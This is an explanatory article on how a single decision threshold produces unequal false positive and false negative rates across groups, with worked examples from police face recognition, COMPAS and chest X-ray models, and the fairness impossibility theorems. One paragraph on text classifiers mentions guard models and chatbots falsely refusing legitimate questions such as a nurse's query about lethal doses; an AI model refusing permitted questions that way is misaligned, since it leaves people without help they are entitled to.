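# How a single decision threshold spreads errors unevenly between groups

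## Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many automated systems give each case a score that estimates, for example, how alike two faces are or how likely a message is to be abusive. They act on every case whose score reaches a cut-off, called the decision threshold, by declaring a match, raising a flag or blocking the message. Operators usually choose a single threshold for everybody, based on results for the whole population, but it can still produce many more mistakes in one group than in another.

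London's Metropolitan Police uses such a system on the street. Cameras film passers-by, and software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist of people the police want to find. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that each comparison yields a similarity score. If the score exceeds a pre-set number, the software raises an alert, and specially trained officers look at the images and decide whether the match is viable and whether to act on it. If there is no alert, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the pre-set number as 0.64 from January to September 2026, in places as different as Ilford High Street and Oxford Circus.

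On 23 February 2024 this system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers near London Bridge station doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted, but they questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

### The rates, worked out on 10,000 cases

A positive is a case the system should act on, such as a wanted person, a fraudulent payment or an abusive message. Every other case is a negative. A false positive occurs when the system acts on a negative, as it did with Thompson, and a false negative occurs when it fails to act on a positive. Writers on lending and hiring often use the words the other way round, so that a "positive" is an applicant who deserves to be accepted. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that this reversal often causes confusion.

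The invented figures below cover 10,000 cases with five possible scores.

| Score | Cases | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 560 | 240 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 3,200 | 320 | 2,880 |
| 0.0 | 4,200 | 0 | 4,200 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Suppose the operator puts the threshold at 0.7. The system then flags 1,600 cases, of which 1,280 are positives and 320 are negatives, and it misses the other 720 positives. The usual rates follow by division:

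- The base rate, the share of cases that truly are positive, is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%.
- The false positive rate, the share of negatives that the system flags, is 320 out of 8,000, or 4%.
- The false negative rate, the share of positives that it misses, is 720 out of 2,000, or 36%.
- The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that truly are positive, is 1,280 out of 1,600, or 80%.
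- Accuracy, the share of all cases that it gets right, is 8,960 out of 10,000, or 89.6%.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), an article by Big Brother Watch, the civil-liberties group whose director is Thompson's co-claimant. The false positive rate was about 0.0003%, but the positive predictive value was zero. A commuter deciding whether to worry about the cameras needs the false positive rate, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the positive predictive value.

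Face recognition has two false positive rates, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) distinguish by task in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When a system compares two photographs to check a claimed identity, the false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it declares to be the same person. When it searches a database, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match above the threshold. A search involves many comparisons, so a tiny false match rate can lead to a much higher rate per search. For example, the Metropolitan Police's watchlist in Croydon on 9 January 2026 held 17,909 entries. If each comparison carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 1.8% of passers-by who were not on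 the list would set off an alert. However, Grother and colleagues found several algorithms whose rate per search barely changed with the size of the database.

The scores in the table are calibrated, unlike face scores. Of the 800 cases with a score of 0.7, exactly 560, or 70%, are positive. A calibrated score means the same probability in every group, so about 70% of cases with a score of 0.7 are positive among men and women, young and old. The requirement applies to each group separately because a score can match the true frequencies over a whole population and still be too high for one group and too low for another. Even a calibrated score only describes a set of cases and does not show whether a particular person in it is positive.

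A similarity score measures only how close two sets of numbers are, on a scale that the vendor defines. Confusing it with a probability can have serious results. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Robert Dillon's case against the police, describes an example, though some of the details remain allegations. In 2023 a police officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, was looking for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant. A sergeant in another force ran photographs of the suspect through a face search, and the officer's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. That score does not mean there was a 93% chance that the pictures showed the same man. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and the prosecutor later dropped the charges.

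### Three ways of choosing a threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives. In the table, a threshold of 0.9 catches 36% of positives at a false positive rate of 1%, and a threshold of 0.4 catches 84% at a rate of 11.5%. Plotting such pairs for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The operator picks one point on this curve, called the operating point. According to the online notes *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. In practice, operators tend to choose using an aggregate metric, which is computed over everyone together.

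The simplest policy is to maximise overall accuracy. With calibrated scores, this means flagging every case that is more likely than not to be positive, so the threshold is one half. In the table, this means flagging cases at 0.7 and above, which produces 1,040 errors, compared with 1,360 for a threshold of 0.9 and 1,240 for one of 0.4. Accuracy is a crude guide even without considering groups, since a system that never flagged anything would still be right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy also weights groups by size, so if a minority accounts for 500 of the 10,000 cases, the system could be wrong about every one of them and still reach 95%.

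A more careful operator assigns a loss to each kind of error and minimises the total expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that a case is positive, *a* the loss from a false positive and *b* the loss from a false negative. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *a* if the case is flagged and *p* × *b* if it is not, so flagging is better whenever *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is again one half. If the loss from a false negative is three times that from a false positive, the threshold is one quarter, and the system in the table should flag everything from 0.4 upwards.

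This calculation assigns a loss to each kind of error, regardless of who bears it. The losses counted are usually the operator's own. In an example from *Classification*, a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. Under the formula, the lender refuses anyone whose chance of repaying is below six in seven, about 86%. The calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to a reliable applicant, and the possibility that most of the reliable applicants refused come from one group.

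Operators most concerned about false positives often set a budget for the overall false positive rate and accept whatever misses result. In the table, a budget of 1% leads to a threshold of 0.9, which produces 80 false positives among 8,000 negatives and misses 64% of positives. The overall rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many negatives each group contains, so the budget does not guarantee each group a 1% rate, though it looks like a guarantee to the public. Suppose 800 of the 8,000 negatives belong to a minority, and 44 of the 80 false positives fall on them. The minority's false positive rate is then 5.5%, everyone else's is 0.5%, and the overall rate is still 1%. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* records that the Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, and that eight of the ten false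 alerts involved people from Black backgrounds. The force considered that sample too small to be meaningful.

All of these methods normally use a common threshold, one cut-off for every group. Grother and colleagues report that the vast majority of biometric systems do this, without adjusting for cameras, surroundings or demographics. The alternative is a separate threshold for each group, usually set to make some error rate equal across groups. One possible target is equalised odds, which requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same in every group.

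### Who bears a false positive

The harm from a false positive depends on what the system is for. When a phone unlocks by face, a false positive lets an impostor in, which harms the phone's owner even if the software has always recognized the owner correctly. Groups whose members the software confuses with one another more often therefore get less protection. A false negative is a nuisance here, since the owner can generally try again. In some access systems impostors are very rare, and Grother and colleagues consider the false negative rate the only one that matters there.

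In a police search, the burden of an error falls on an innocent person with no connection to the system, who becomes a suspect. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. The force responded that its officers had visually assessed the match themselves. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a face search returns people who look like the suspect, and a person comparing the two pictures is likely to notice the same resemblance. Similarly, a restaurant manager picked Dillon out of a photo line-up that police had built around the search result. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another man's wrongful-arrest suit proceed, ruling that a face match alone cannot justify an arrest,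 according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Some police searches effectively have no threshold. In what Grother and colleagues call investigation, the operator sets it to zero and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever the search is for. Every search for a person who is not in the database therefore produces false positives. The false positive identification rate is 100% for all groups, and any difference between groups comes from how human reviewers treat the list. The complaint in Dillon's case describes a candidate list and gives no numerical cut-off, so his arrest is better evidence of how a false match affects a person than of the effects of a particular threshold.

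When a classifier screens text, a false positive silences or turns away a legitimate user. A filter might remove a post that quotes a slur to complain about it. Companies often pair the language model behind a chatbot with a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks inputs and outputs it scores as harmful. The guard model may block a nurse's question about lethal doses. The language model may also wrongly decline the question, which is called a false refusal. False negatives harm other people, such as the target of abuse that the filter missed.

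### A gap in scores and a gap in outcomes

Two groups can receive different scores without anyone being treated differently. Suppose comparisons between different people never score above 0.50 in one group but reach 0.60 in another. With a threshold of 0.64, neither group has any false matches. Lowering it to 0.55 produces false matches only in the second group, even though the faces and software have not changed. Grother and colleagues therefore distinguish a difference in score distributions, which has no consequences by itself, from a difference in outcomes, which arises when an operator compares the scores with a threshold.

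They also object to the common academic practice of comparing groups' false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate. The researcher in effect adjusts the threshold for each group until it has, say, 1% false positives, and then counts the misses. This removes any difference in false positives before the comparison starts, but a deployed system with one fixed threshold still produces that difference. The figures that matter are both error rates for each group at the threshold actually in use, and few studies report them.

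When NIST measured outcomes this way, false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred. Why does a threshold that looks good for the whole population give some groups so many more false positives than others, and what, if anything, should its operator do about it?

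## How one threshold for everyone gives groups different error rates

A single threshold gives groups different error rates because their scores are distributed differently around it. The smaller a group is, the higher its false positive rate can go while the overall rate stays within its limit.

### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose a population contains *N* negatives, of whom *N<sub>g</sub>* belong to group *g*, and the system wrongly flags *F<sub>g</sub>* of those. The group's false positive rate is *F<sub>g</sub>* / *N<sub>g</sub>*. The overall rate is the sum of all the *F<sub>g</sub>* divided by *N*. Since each *F<sub>g</sub>* equals the group's rate times *N<sub>g</sub>*, the overall rate can also take this form:

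overall rate = *w*<sub>1</sub> × rate<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> × rate<sub>2</sub> + …, where *w<sub>g</sub>* = *N<sub>g</sub>* / *N*

The weight *w<sub>g</sub>* is the group's share of all negatives. A group with 2% of the negatives and a false positive rate of 20% adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. If everyone else has a false positive rate of 0.61%, the overall rate is 1.0%. This meets an operator's limit of 1%, even though the system flags one in five of the group's negatives.

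The same formula shows how high a group's false positive rate can go under an overall budget. No group can contribute more than the whole total, so its rate cannot exceed the overall rate divided by its share of the negatives. With a 1% budget, the ceiling for a group with 2% of the negatives is 50%. For a group with 1% of the negatives, the ceiling is 100%, so the budget does not limit its rate at all.

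### When one group's scores run higher

In a simple example, group A has 90% of the negatives and group B has 10%. The scores of A's negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of B's negatives are also normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but their mean is 0.5. The operator wants an overall false positive rate of 1%.

For any threshold *t*, A's false positive rate is the share of the standard bell curve above *t*. B's rate is the share above *t* − 0.5, since moving the curve up half a unit has the same effect as moving the threshold down half a unit. A threshold of 2.33 gives A a rate of 1% and B a rate of 3.4%, for a total of 1.2%. To bring the total down to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 2.41, where A's rate is 0.80%, B's is 2.8%, and the total is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.0%. Out of a million negatives, the system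 then wrongly flags about 7,200 people in A and 2,800 in B, so B has 10% of the negatives and 28% of the false positives.

B's rate also depends on its share of the negatives, because the threshold fits everyone else more closely when that share is smaller. If B supplied half of the negatives, the operator would need a threshold of about 2.65, and B's rate would be 1.6%. If B supplied 1% of them, the threshold would fall to about 2.34 and B's rate would rise to 3.3%. The software and the faces, messages or loan files are the same in all three cases.

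An upward shift in a group's scores gives it more false positives but fewer misses. Suppose the scores of A's positives are centred on 3 and those of B's positives on 3.5, both with standard deviation 1. At a threshold of 2.41, the system misses 28% of A's positives and 14% of B's.

Shifts of this kind can arise when a score leaves out something relevant. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women typically commit fewer future violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex can be systematically too high for women. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have therefore adopted separate tools for women and men.

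In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) studied 117 models, each of which looks for one of 13 findings in chest X-rays. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positives in a pooled validation set. The researchers first compared how well each model ranked patients, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. This measure does not depend on the threshold. Within each of the two American hospitals that recorded race, no model showed a statistically significant difference between races in how well it ranked patients.

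At the common threshold, the gap in false positive rates between the highest and lowest race groups was significant in 107 of the 117 models in one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other hospital it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the median false positive rate was 28% for White patients and 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients. The models also caught the finding in 70% of White patients' X-rays that showed it, compared with 50% for Hispanic or Latino patients. Fewer false positives alongside more missed findings is the pattern expected from a shift in scores.

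The result does not rule out some difference in ranking. In the first hospital, the median observed difference in area was 0.060, but the typical test could detect only differences above about 0.082. The pattern also does not prove that the scores were wrong for anyone, because a real difference between groups in how common a condition is can produce it.

### When base rates differ and the scores are calibrated

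The three invented groups below have 1,000 members each. Every score is calibrated, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Group | Members above the threshold | Members below it | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 at 0.6 | 500 at 0.2 | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| D | 200 at 0.6 | 800 at 0.2 | 28% | 11% | 57% |
| E | 500 at 0.8 | 500 at 0.0 | 40% | 17% | 0% |

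In group C, the system flags 500 people, including 200 of the group's 600 negatives, for a false positive rate of 33%. In group D, it flags 80 of 720 negatives, or 11%. A negative in C is therefore three times as likely to be flagged as a negative in D, even though the system treats people with the same score identically and 60% of the people it flags in each group are positive. C has more false positives and fewer misses because of its higher base rate.

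Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) get the same effect from a simulation with continuous scores in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They generated 20,000 people in two equal groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and gave both groups an equally informative signal. At a common threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate was 26.7% in the group with the higher base rate and 9.3% in the other, while the false negative rates were 28.2% and 52.6%. The positive predictive values were much closer, at 73.1% and 68.5%. The gap in error rates persisted at every common threshold they tried.

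An auditor cannot tell this case from the shift between A and B by error rates alone, because in both, the group with higher scores has more false positives and fewer misses. The auditor can distinguish them by comparing the share of people who are positive in each group at the same score. If the scores are too high for one group, that group has a smaller share of positives at each score. The shares are equal if the base rates differ and the scores are calibrated.

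That check needs accurate records of who is positive. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that American police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially a minor one such as drug use. A score that predicts arrest can then pass the check in both groups and still overstate how often one group offends. They call this label bias and consider it hard to correct, because researchers can usually observe only arrests and convictions.

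Groups C and E show that error rates can differ even when base rates are the same. Both have a base rate of 40%, and the system flags half the members of each. C's false positive rate is twice E's because the people flagged in C are only just above the threshold, where four in ten are negatives, while those flagged in E are well above it, where two in ten are. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this as the problem of infra-marginality. The marginal cases, those at the threshold, show what standard the operator applies. A false positive rate counts every negative above the threshold, however far above, so it depends on how risk is spread through the group as well as on the standard.

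*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) turns the idea into a measure of how far a system's decisions depart from an ideal rule that applies one threshold to each person's true probability. The system in the table would get a perfect result of zero if its scores were each person's true probability, but its false positive rates would still range from 11% to 33%.

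Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that accurate risk scores can be expected to produce unequal error rates, and that these are poor evidence of discrimination. Their argument is sound for accurate risk scores but does not apply to face recognition, because the proportion of wanted people in a group has no effect on how alike two of its innocent members look. Base rates therefore cannot explain the gaps in false match rates that Grother and colleagues measured.

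### When the scores are less informative for one group

A score can also separate positives from negatives less well in one group than in another. Suppose a third group has the same average scores as A, 0 for negatives and 3 for positives, but a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because its members' photographs are of lower quality. At the threshold of 2.41, the group's false positive rate is 5.4%, against 0.80% in A, and the system misses 35% of its positives, against 28% in A. A separate threshold cannot fix both error rates, because raising it until the group's false positive rate fell to 0.80% would make the system miss 66% of the group's positives.

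If the weaker scores are calibrated, their effect on false positives depends on the threshold. Calibrated scores that carry little information are all close to the group's base rate. If the base rate is 20% and the scores carry no information, every member scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 then flags nobody, so the false positive rate is zero and the system misses every positive. A threshold of 0.1 flags everybody, so the false positive rate is 100% and the system misses no positives.

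Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a lender could discriminate while using calibrated scores. A bank that wanted to refuse loans to minority applicants could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. The scores would be calibrated if applicants of both races defaulted at similar rates within each neighbourhood, but the bank would turn away every reliable borrower who lived in a high-risk area. An inexperienced developer can cause the same problem by leaving out a useful predictor.

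In the chest X-ray study, age looked more like this case than race did. Within hospitals, the ranking differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and false positive rates differed in 116. Closing the age gaps in ranking would require a better model, unlike closing the race gaps.

### What ordinary training produces

Developers usually train a model only to minimize its average prediction error. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) found that this tends to produce scores that are calibrated for each group, even if the developer never mentions the groups, but does not give equal error rates when base rates differ.

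Their first result compares the model with the best possible score, which uses all the available features and each person's group. The excess loss is the model's average squared error minus that of the best possible score. The average distance between a group's scores and its true frequencies is at most 2 × √(excess loss / *p*), where *p* is the group's share of the population. With an excess loss of 0.0001, scores can be off by up to about 2 percentage points on average in a group with 90% of the population, and by up to about 14 points in a group with 2%. These are upper limits, and a small group's scores may be much more accurate. But Liu and colleagues also constructed cases in which a small group's error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of its members in the training data, whatever learning method the developer uses.

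The second result gives a minimum for how much groups' average scores differ among people with the same true outcome, such as all the negatives. For the best possible score, the distance between a group's average score and the average for everyone with the same outcome, averaged over groups and outcomes, is at least *C* × *Q*. *C* is the share of the variation in outcomes that the features and the group cannot explain, and *Q* is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall one. For two equal-sized groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Q* is 0.10, so if 70% of the variation is unexplained, the minimum is 0.07. Better training cannot remove this gap, because it brings a model closer to the best possible score, which has the gap too. When groups' average scores differ among people with the same outcome, their error rates must also differ at some thresholds.

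Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on census records of 48,842 people, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender, and nearly as well calibrated when the model used neither attribute. As the researchers added training data, the race gap in calibration shrank towards zero, but the race gap in average scores among people with the same outcome did not.

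A model tends towards calibration only if it is flexible enough, its training data are plentiful, and the available features roughly reveal the group. A risk score that ignores sex can fail the last condition and so be too high for women. The theory also covers only models that predict an outcome, so it leaves out face-matching software, which developers train to tell faces apart. Liu and colleagues conclude from their result that calibration is a suitable standard of fairness only where one would already expect ordinary training to be fair.

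### Why a stricter threshold widens the ratio

An operator who sees too many false positives will naturally raise the threshold. This reduces false positives for everyone, but unequally. The table continues the example of groups A and B.

| Overall false positive rate | Threshold | Rate in A | Rate in B | B's rate ÷ A's | B's share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 8.9% | 19.9% | 2.2 | 20% |
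| 1% | 2.41 | 0.80% | 2.8% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 3.19 | 0.071% | 0.36% | 5.0 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 3.83 | 0.0064% | 0.043% | 6.8 | 43% |

Lowering the overall rate from 1% to 0.01% cuts A's rate by a factor of about 125 and B's by a factor of about 65, so the ratio of B's rate to A's nearly doubles, from about 3.5 to about 7. B's rate at any threshold equals A's rate at a threshold half a unit lower, so the ratio depends on how much the tail of the bell curve shrinks over that half unit. A normal tail shrinks by a larger proportion over each half unit the further out it goes, so the ratio grows as the threshold rises. If the tail shrank at a constant proportional rate, the ratio would be the same at every threshold.

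Whether the stricter threshold is fairer depends on the measure. The gap between the groups' false positive rates falls from 2 percentage points to less than 0.04, and an innocent member of B is much less likely to be flagged. But B now accounts for 43% of the false positives, though it has only a tenth of the negatives. The system also misses far more positives, about 80% in A and 63% in B, compared with 28% and 14% at the looser threshold.

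Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, finds the same widening in systems that count coincidences. These systems check each person against a long list of suspicious attributes, such as having been near a crime scene, and flag anyone whose matches reach a set number. In one example, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, and the system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. An innocent resident has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute in one neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the other, where surveillance is heavier. The system flags 1.4% of innocent residents in the first and 32.3% in the second, so four times the chance of a match leads to about 23 times as many false alerts.

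Pollanen also built a toy screening system from 30,162 census records, with 15 indicators such as high income, self-employment and foreign birth. None of these is evidence of wrongdoing, so Pollanen treated everyone as innocent and every flag as false. Asian-Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 indicators on average, the most of any sizeable group, and Black women matched 1.49, the fewest. With a threshold of three matches, the system flagged these men 4.1 times as often as these women. With thresholds of four, five and six, the ratio was 8.7, 15.5 and 30.3, and at seven it was 107.

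One more flagged woman would have halved the last ratio, because the reported rates correspond to 46 of 601 men and only one of 1,399 women. The ratio's steady growth at lower thresholds rests on more cases and fits the theory that each extra required match multiplies it. At eight matches, the men made up 2% of the population and 17% of the false alerts, though that is only about 16 people. The indicators are also arbitrary, so the exercise illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show which groups a real system would flag.

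Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, varied the threshold of a face-matching model and measured the gaps between groups as differences. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates shrank towards zero and the gap in false negative rates grew. The shrinking gap is expected from the table above, since every false positive rate approaches zero. An auditor who looked only at that difference would conclude that a stricter threshold had made the system fairer, and would miss any growth in the ratio between the groups' false positive rates.

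Alsayed sorted people by the first letter of their names, so the study is weak evidence about real groups. At one threshold, the false positive rate was 5% for names from A to F and 10% for names from S to Z. This twofold gap is most likely an accident of which people and photographs fell into each group. The results for misses are also hard to reconcile, because the paper describes the gap in miss rates as low and stable in one place and as approaching its maximum in another.

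### Why a small tuning set hides the gap

Operators choose a threshold by testing candidates on a tuning set, a collection of cases whose true status they know. Suppose the set contains 10,000 negatives, of whom 200 come from a small group. With a false positive budget of 1%, the operator accepts about 100 false positives. If the small group's actual false positive rate is 2.8%, about six of the 100 come from that group, and the total doesn't reveal its higher rate.

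Calculating the group's false positive rate separately gives only a rough estimate when the group has 200 people. With a true rate of 2.8%, the number of false positives could easily be anything from two to ten, which would suggest a rate between 1% and 5%. The problem is much worse at strict thresholds. If the overall target is 0.01% and the group's true rate is 0.043%, the operator has a better than 90% chance of seeing no false positives in the group. But a count of zero among 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%, which is 150 times the target. The operator would need about 2,300 negatives from the group to expect even one false positive.

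Small samples can also make error rates differ between groups by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues note that the gap between the best and worst group is always above zero in practice, even if a model treats all groups equally. In the first hospital, they estimated that chance alone would put the race groups' false positive rates about 4 points apart. Several X-rays often came from the same patient, so they provided less information than the same number of X-rays from different patients would. To test the effect of this, they shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining difference was accidental. A test that treated images as independent still found about half of the differences in false positive rates significant at the usual 5% level, while a test that resampled whole patients did so about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

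Adding data from elsewhere can also mislead. When the researchers pooled patients from all the hospitals, race differences in ranking became significant in 40 of the 117 models, although neither hospital had shown any by itself. The hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races.

The mix of groups in a tuning set can also differ from the mix where the system will run. Suppose the operator tunes the system for A and B with 10% of the negatives from B, then installs it in a district where half the negatives are from B. The threshold is still 2.41 and each group's false positive rate is unchanged, but the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.8%.

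## What the impossibility theorems prove about error rates

Although their scores were calibrated, groups C and D had different false positive rates because their base rates differed. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved that several reasonable standards of equal treatment cannot all hold at once when base rates differ. They were responding to a public argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

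### The COMPAS dispute

The argument began in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an article by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. Its reporters found that COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica counted every score of 5 or higher as a flag and every new arrest within two years as reoffending.

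| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a score of 5 or more. With a threshold of 8, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so a stricter threshold again widened the ratio.

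Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes two versions of this defence. Northpointe showed that the positive predictive values were about equal in the two groups, a standard called predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who also criticised ProPublica, showed that the scores were calibrated by race.

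ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same errors by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 false positives among Black defendants by the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, which gives 45%. Northpointe's standard is to divide them by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, which gives 37%. The same calculation for white defendants gives 41%.

Northpointe's defence held approximately for race but not for sex. ProPublica found that among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years.

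### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that if two groups have equal predictive values but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, a base rate of 50%, a false negative rate of 30% and a positive predictive value of 70%. The system flags 350 of the group's 500 positives. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, including 150 of the 500 negatives. The false positive rate is therefore 30%.

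In a second group of 1,000, the base rate is 30% and the other two figures are the same as in the first group. The system flags 210 of the 300 positives. It flags 300 people in total, so the other 90 are negatives. The group has 700 negatives, so the false positive rate is 90/700, or 12.9%.

The same steps work for any group. Let *p* be the base rate, and let FPR, FNR and PPV be the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. The true positives are a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Dividing by the share of negatives, 1 − *p*, gives the identity:

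FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the only term that can differ is *p* / (1 − *p*), the odds of being positive, so different base rates mean different false positive rates. An operator who equalises two of the three measures has to let the third differ, as these combinations for the two invented groups show.

| Equal in both groups | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
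|---|---|---|
| PPV 70%, FNR 30% | FPR 30.0% | FPR 12.9% |
| PPV 70%, FPR 12.9% | FNR 70% | FNR 30% |
| FNR 30%, FPR 12.9% | PPV 84.5% | PPV 70% |

The identity gives the arithmetically possible combinations, but a given score may not be accurate enough to reach them. In the Broward data, Chouldechova calculated that equalising false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. She suggested that letting the predictive values differ may be preferable, at least in some cases.

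The identity also shows how much each term contributed to the gap in Broward. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high, and among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS flagged 1.38 times as large a share of Black defendants as of white defendants. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants multiplied the ratio by 0.85. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the ratio would have been 1.63, so the identity does not make the observed ratio of 1.91 inevitable.

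Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap could affect sentencing. If a court added a year to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flagged, the average sentences of Black and white defendants who would not reoffend would differ by that year multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With the Broward rates, the Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average.

Differences in criminal record account for only part of this gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a score of 5 or more were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining gap is not proof of bias by itself, because the identity also applies within any subgroup where base rates differ.

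### The Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan theorem

Chouldechova's identity describes decisions at one threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** The scores are calibrated in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class.** The average score of negatives is the same in both groups.
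- **Balance for the positive class.** The average score of positives is the same in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of equal false positive and false negative rates that compare the groups' average scores instead of applying a threshold. The theorem proves that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

Both exceptions are easy to construct. If the available information shows with certainty who is positive, the system can give every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, it can give everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but does not distinguish between people.

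The proof starts from the total of all the scores in a group. If 800 people have a calibrated score of 0.7, their scores add up to 560, and 560 of them are positives. Adding up every score in the same way shows that a group's total equals its number of positives. Let *x* be the average score of negatives and *y* the average score of positives. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives:

(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*

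For a base rate of 50%, this simplifies to *x* + *y* = 1. For a base rate of 30%, it is 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups, so both equations must hold. Replacing *y* with 1 − *x* in the second gives 0.4*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same result, because the two equations describe different lines that cross only at that point.

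The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or give one sex a higher average score among healthy people or among carriers.

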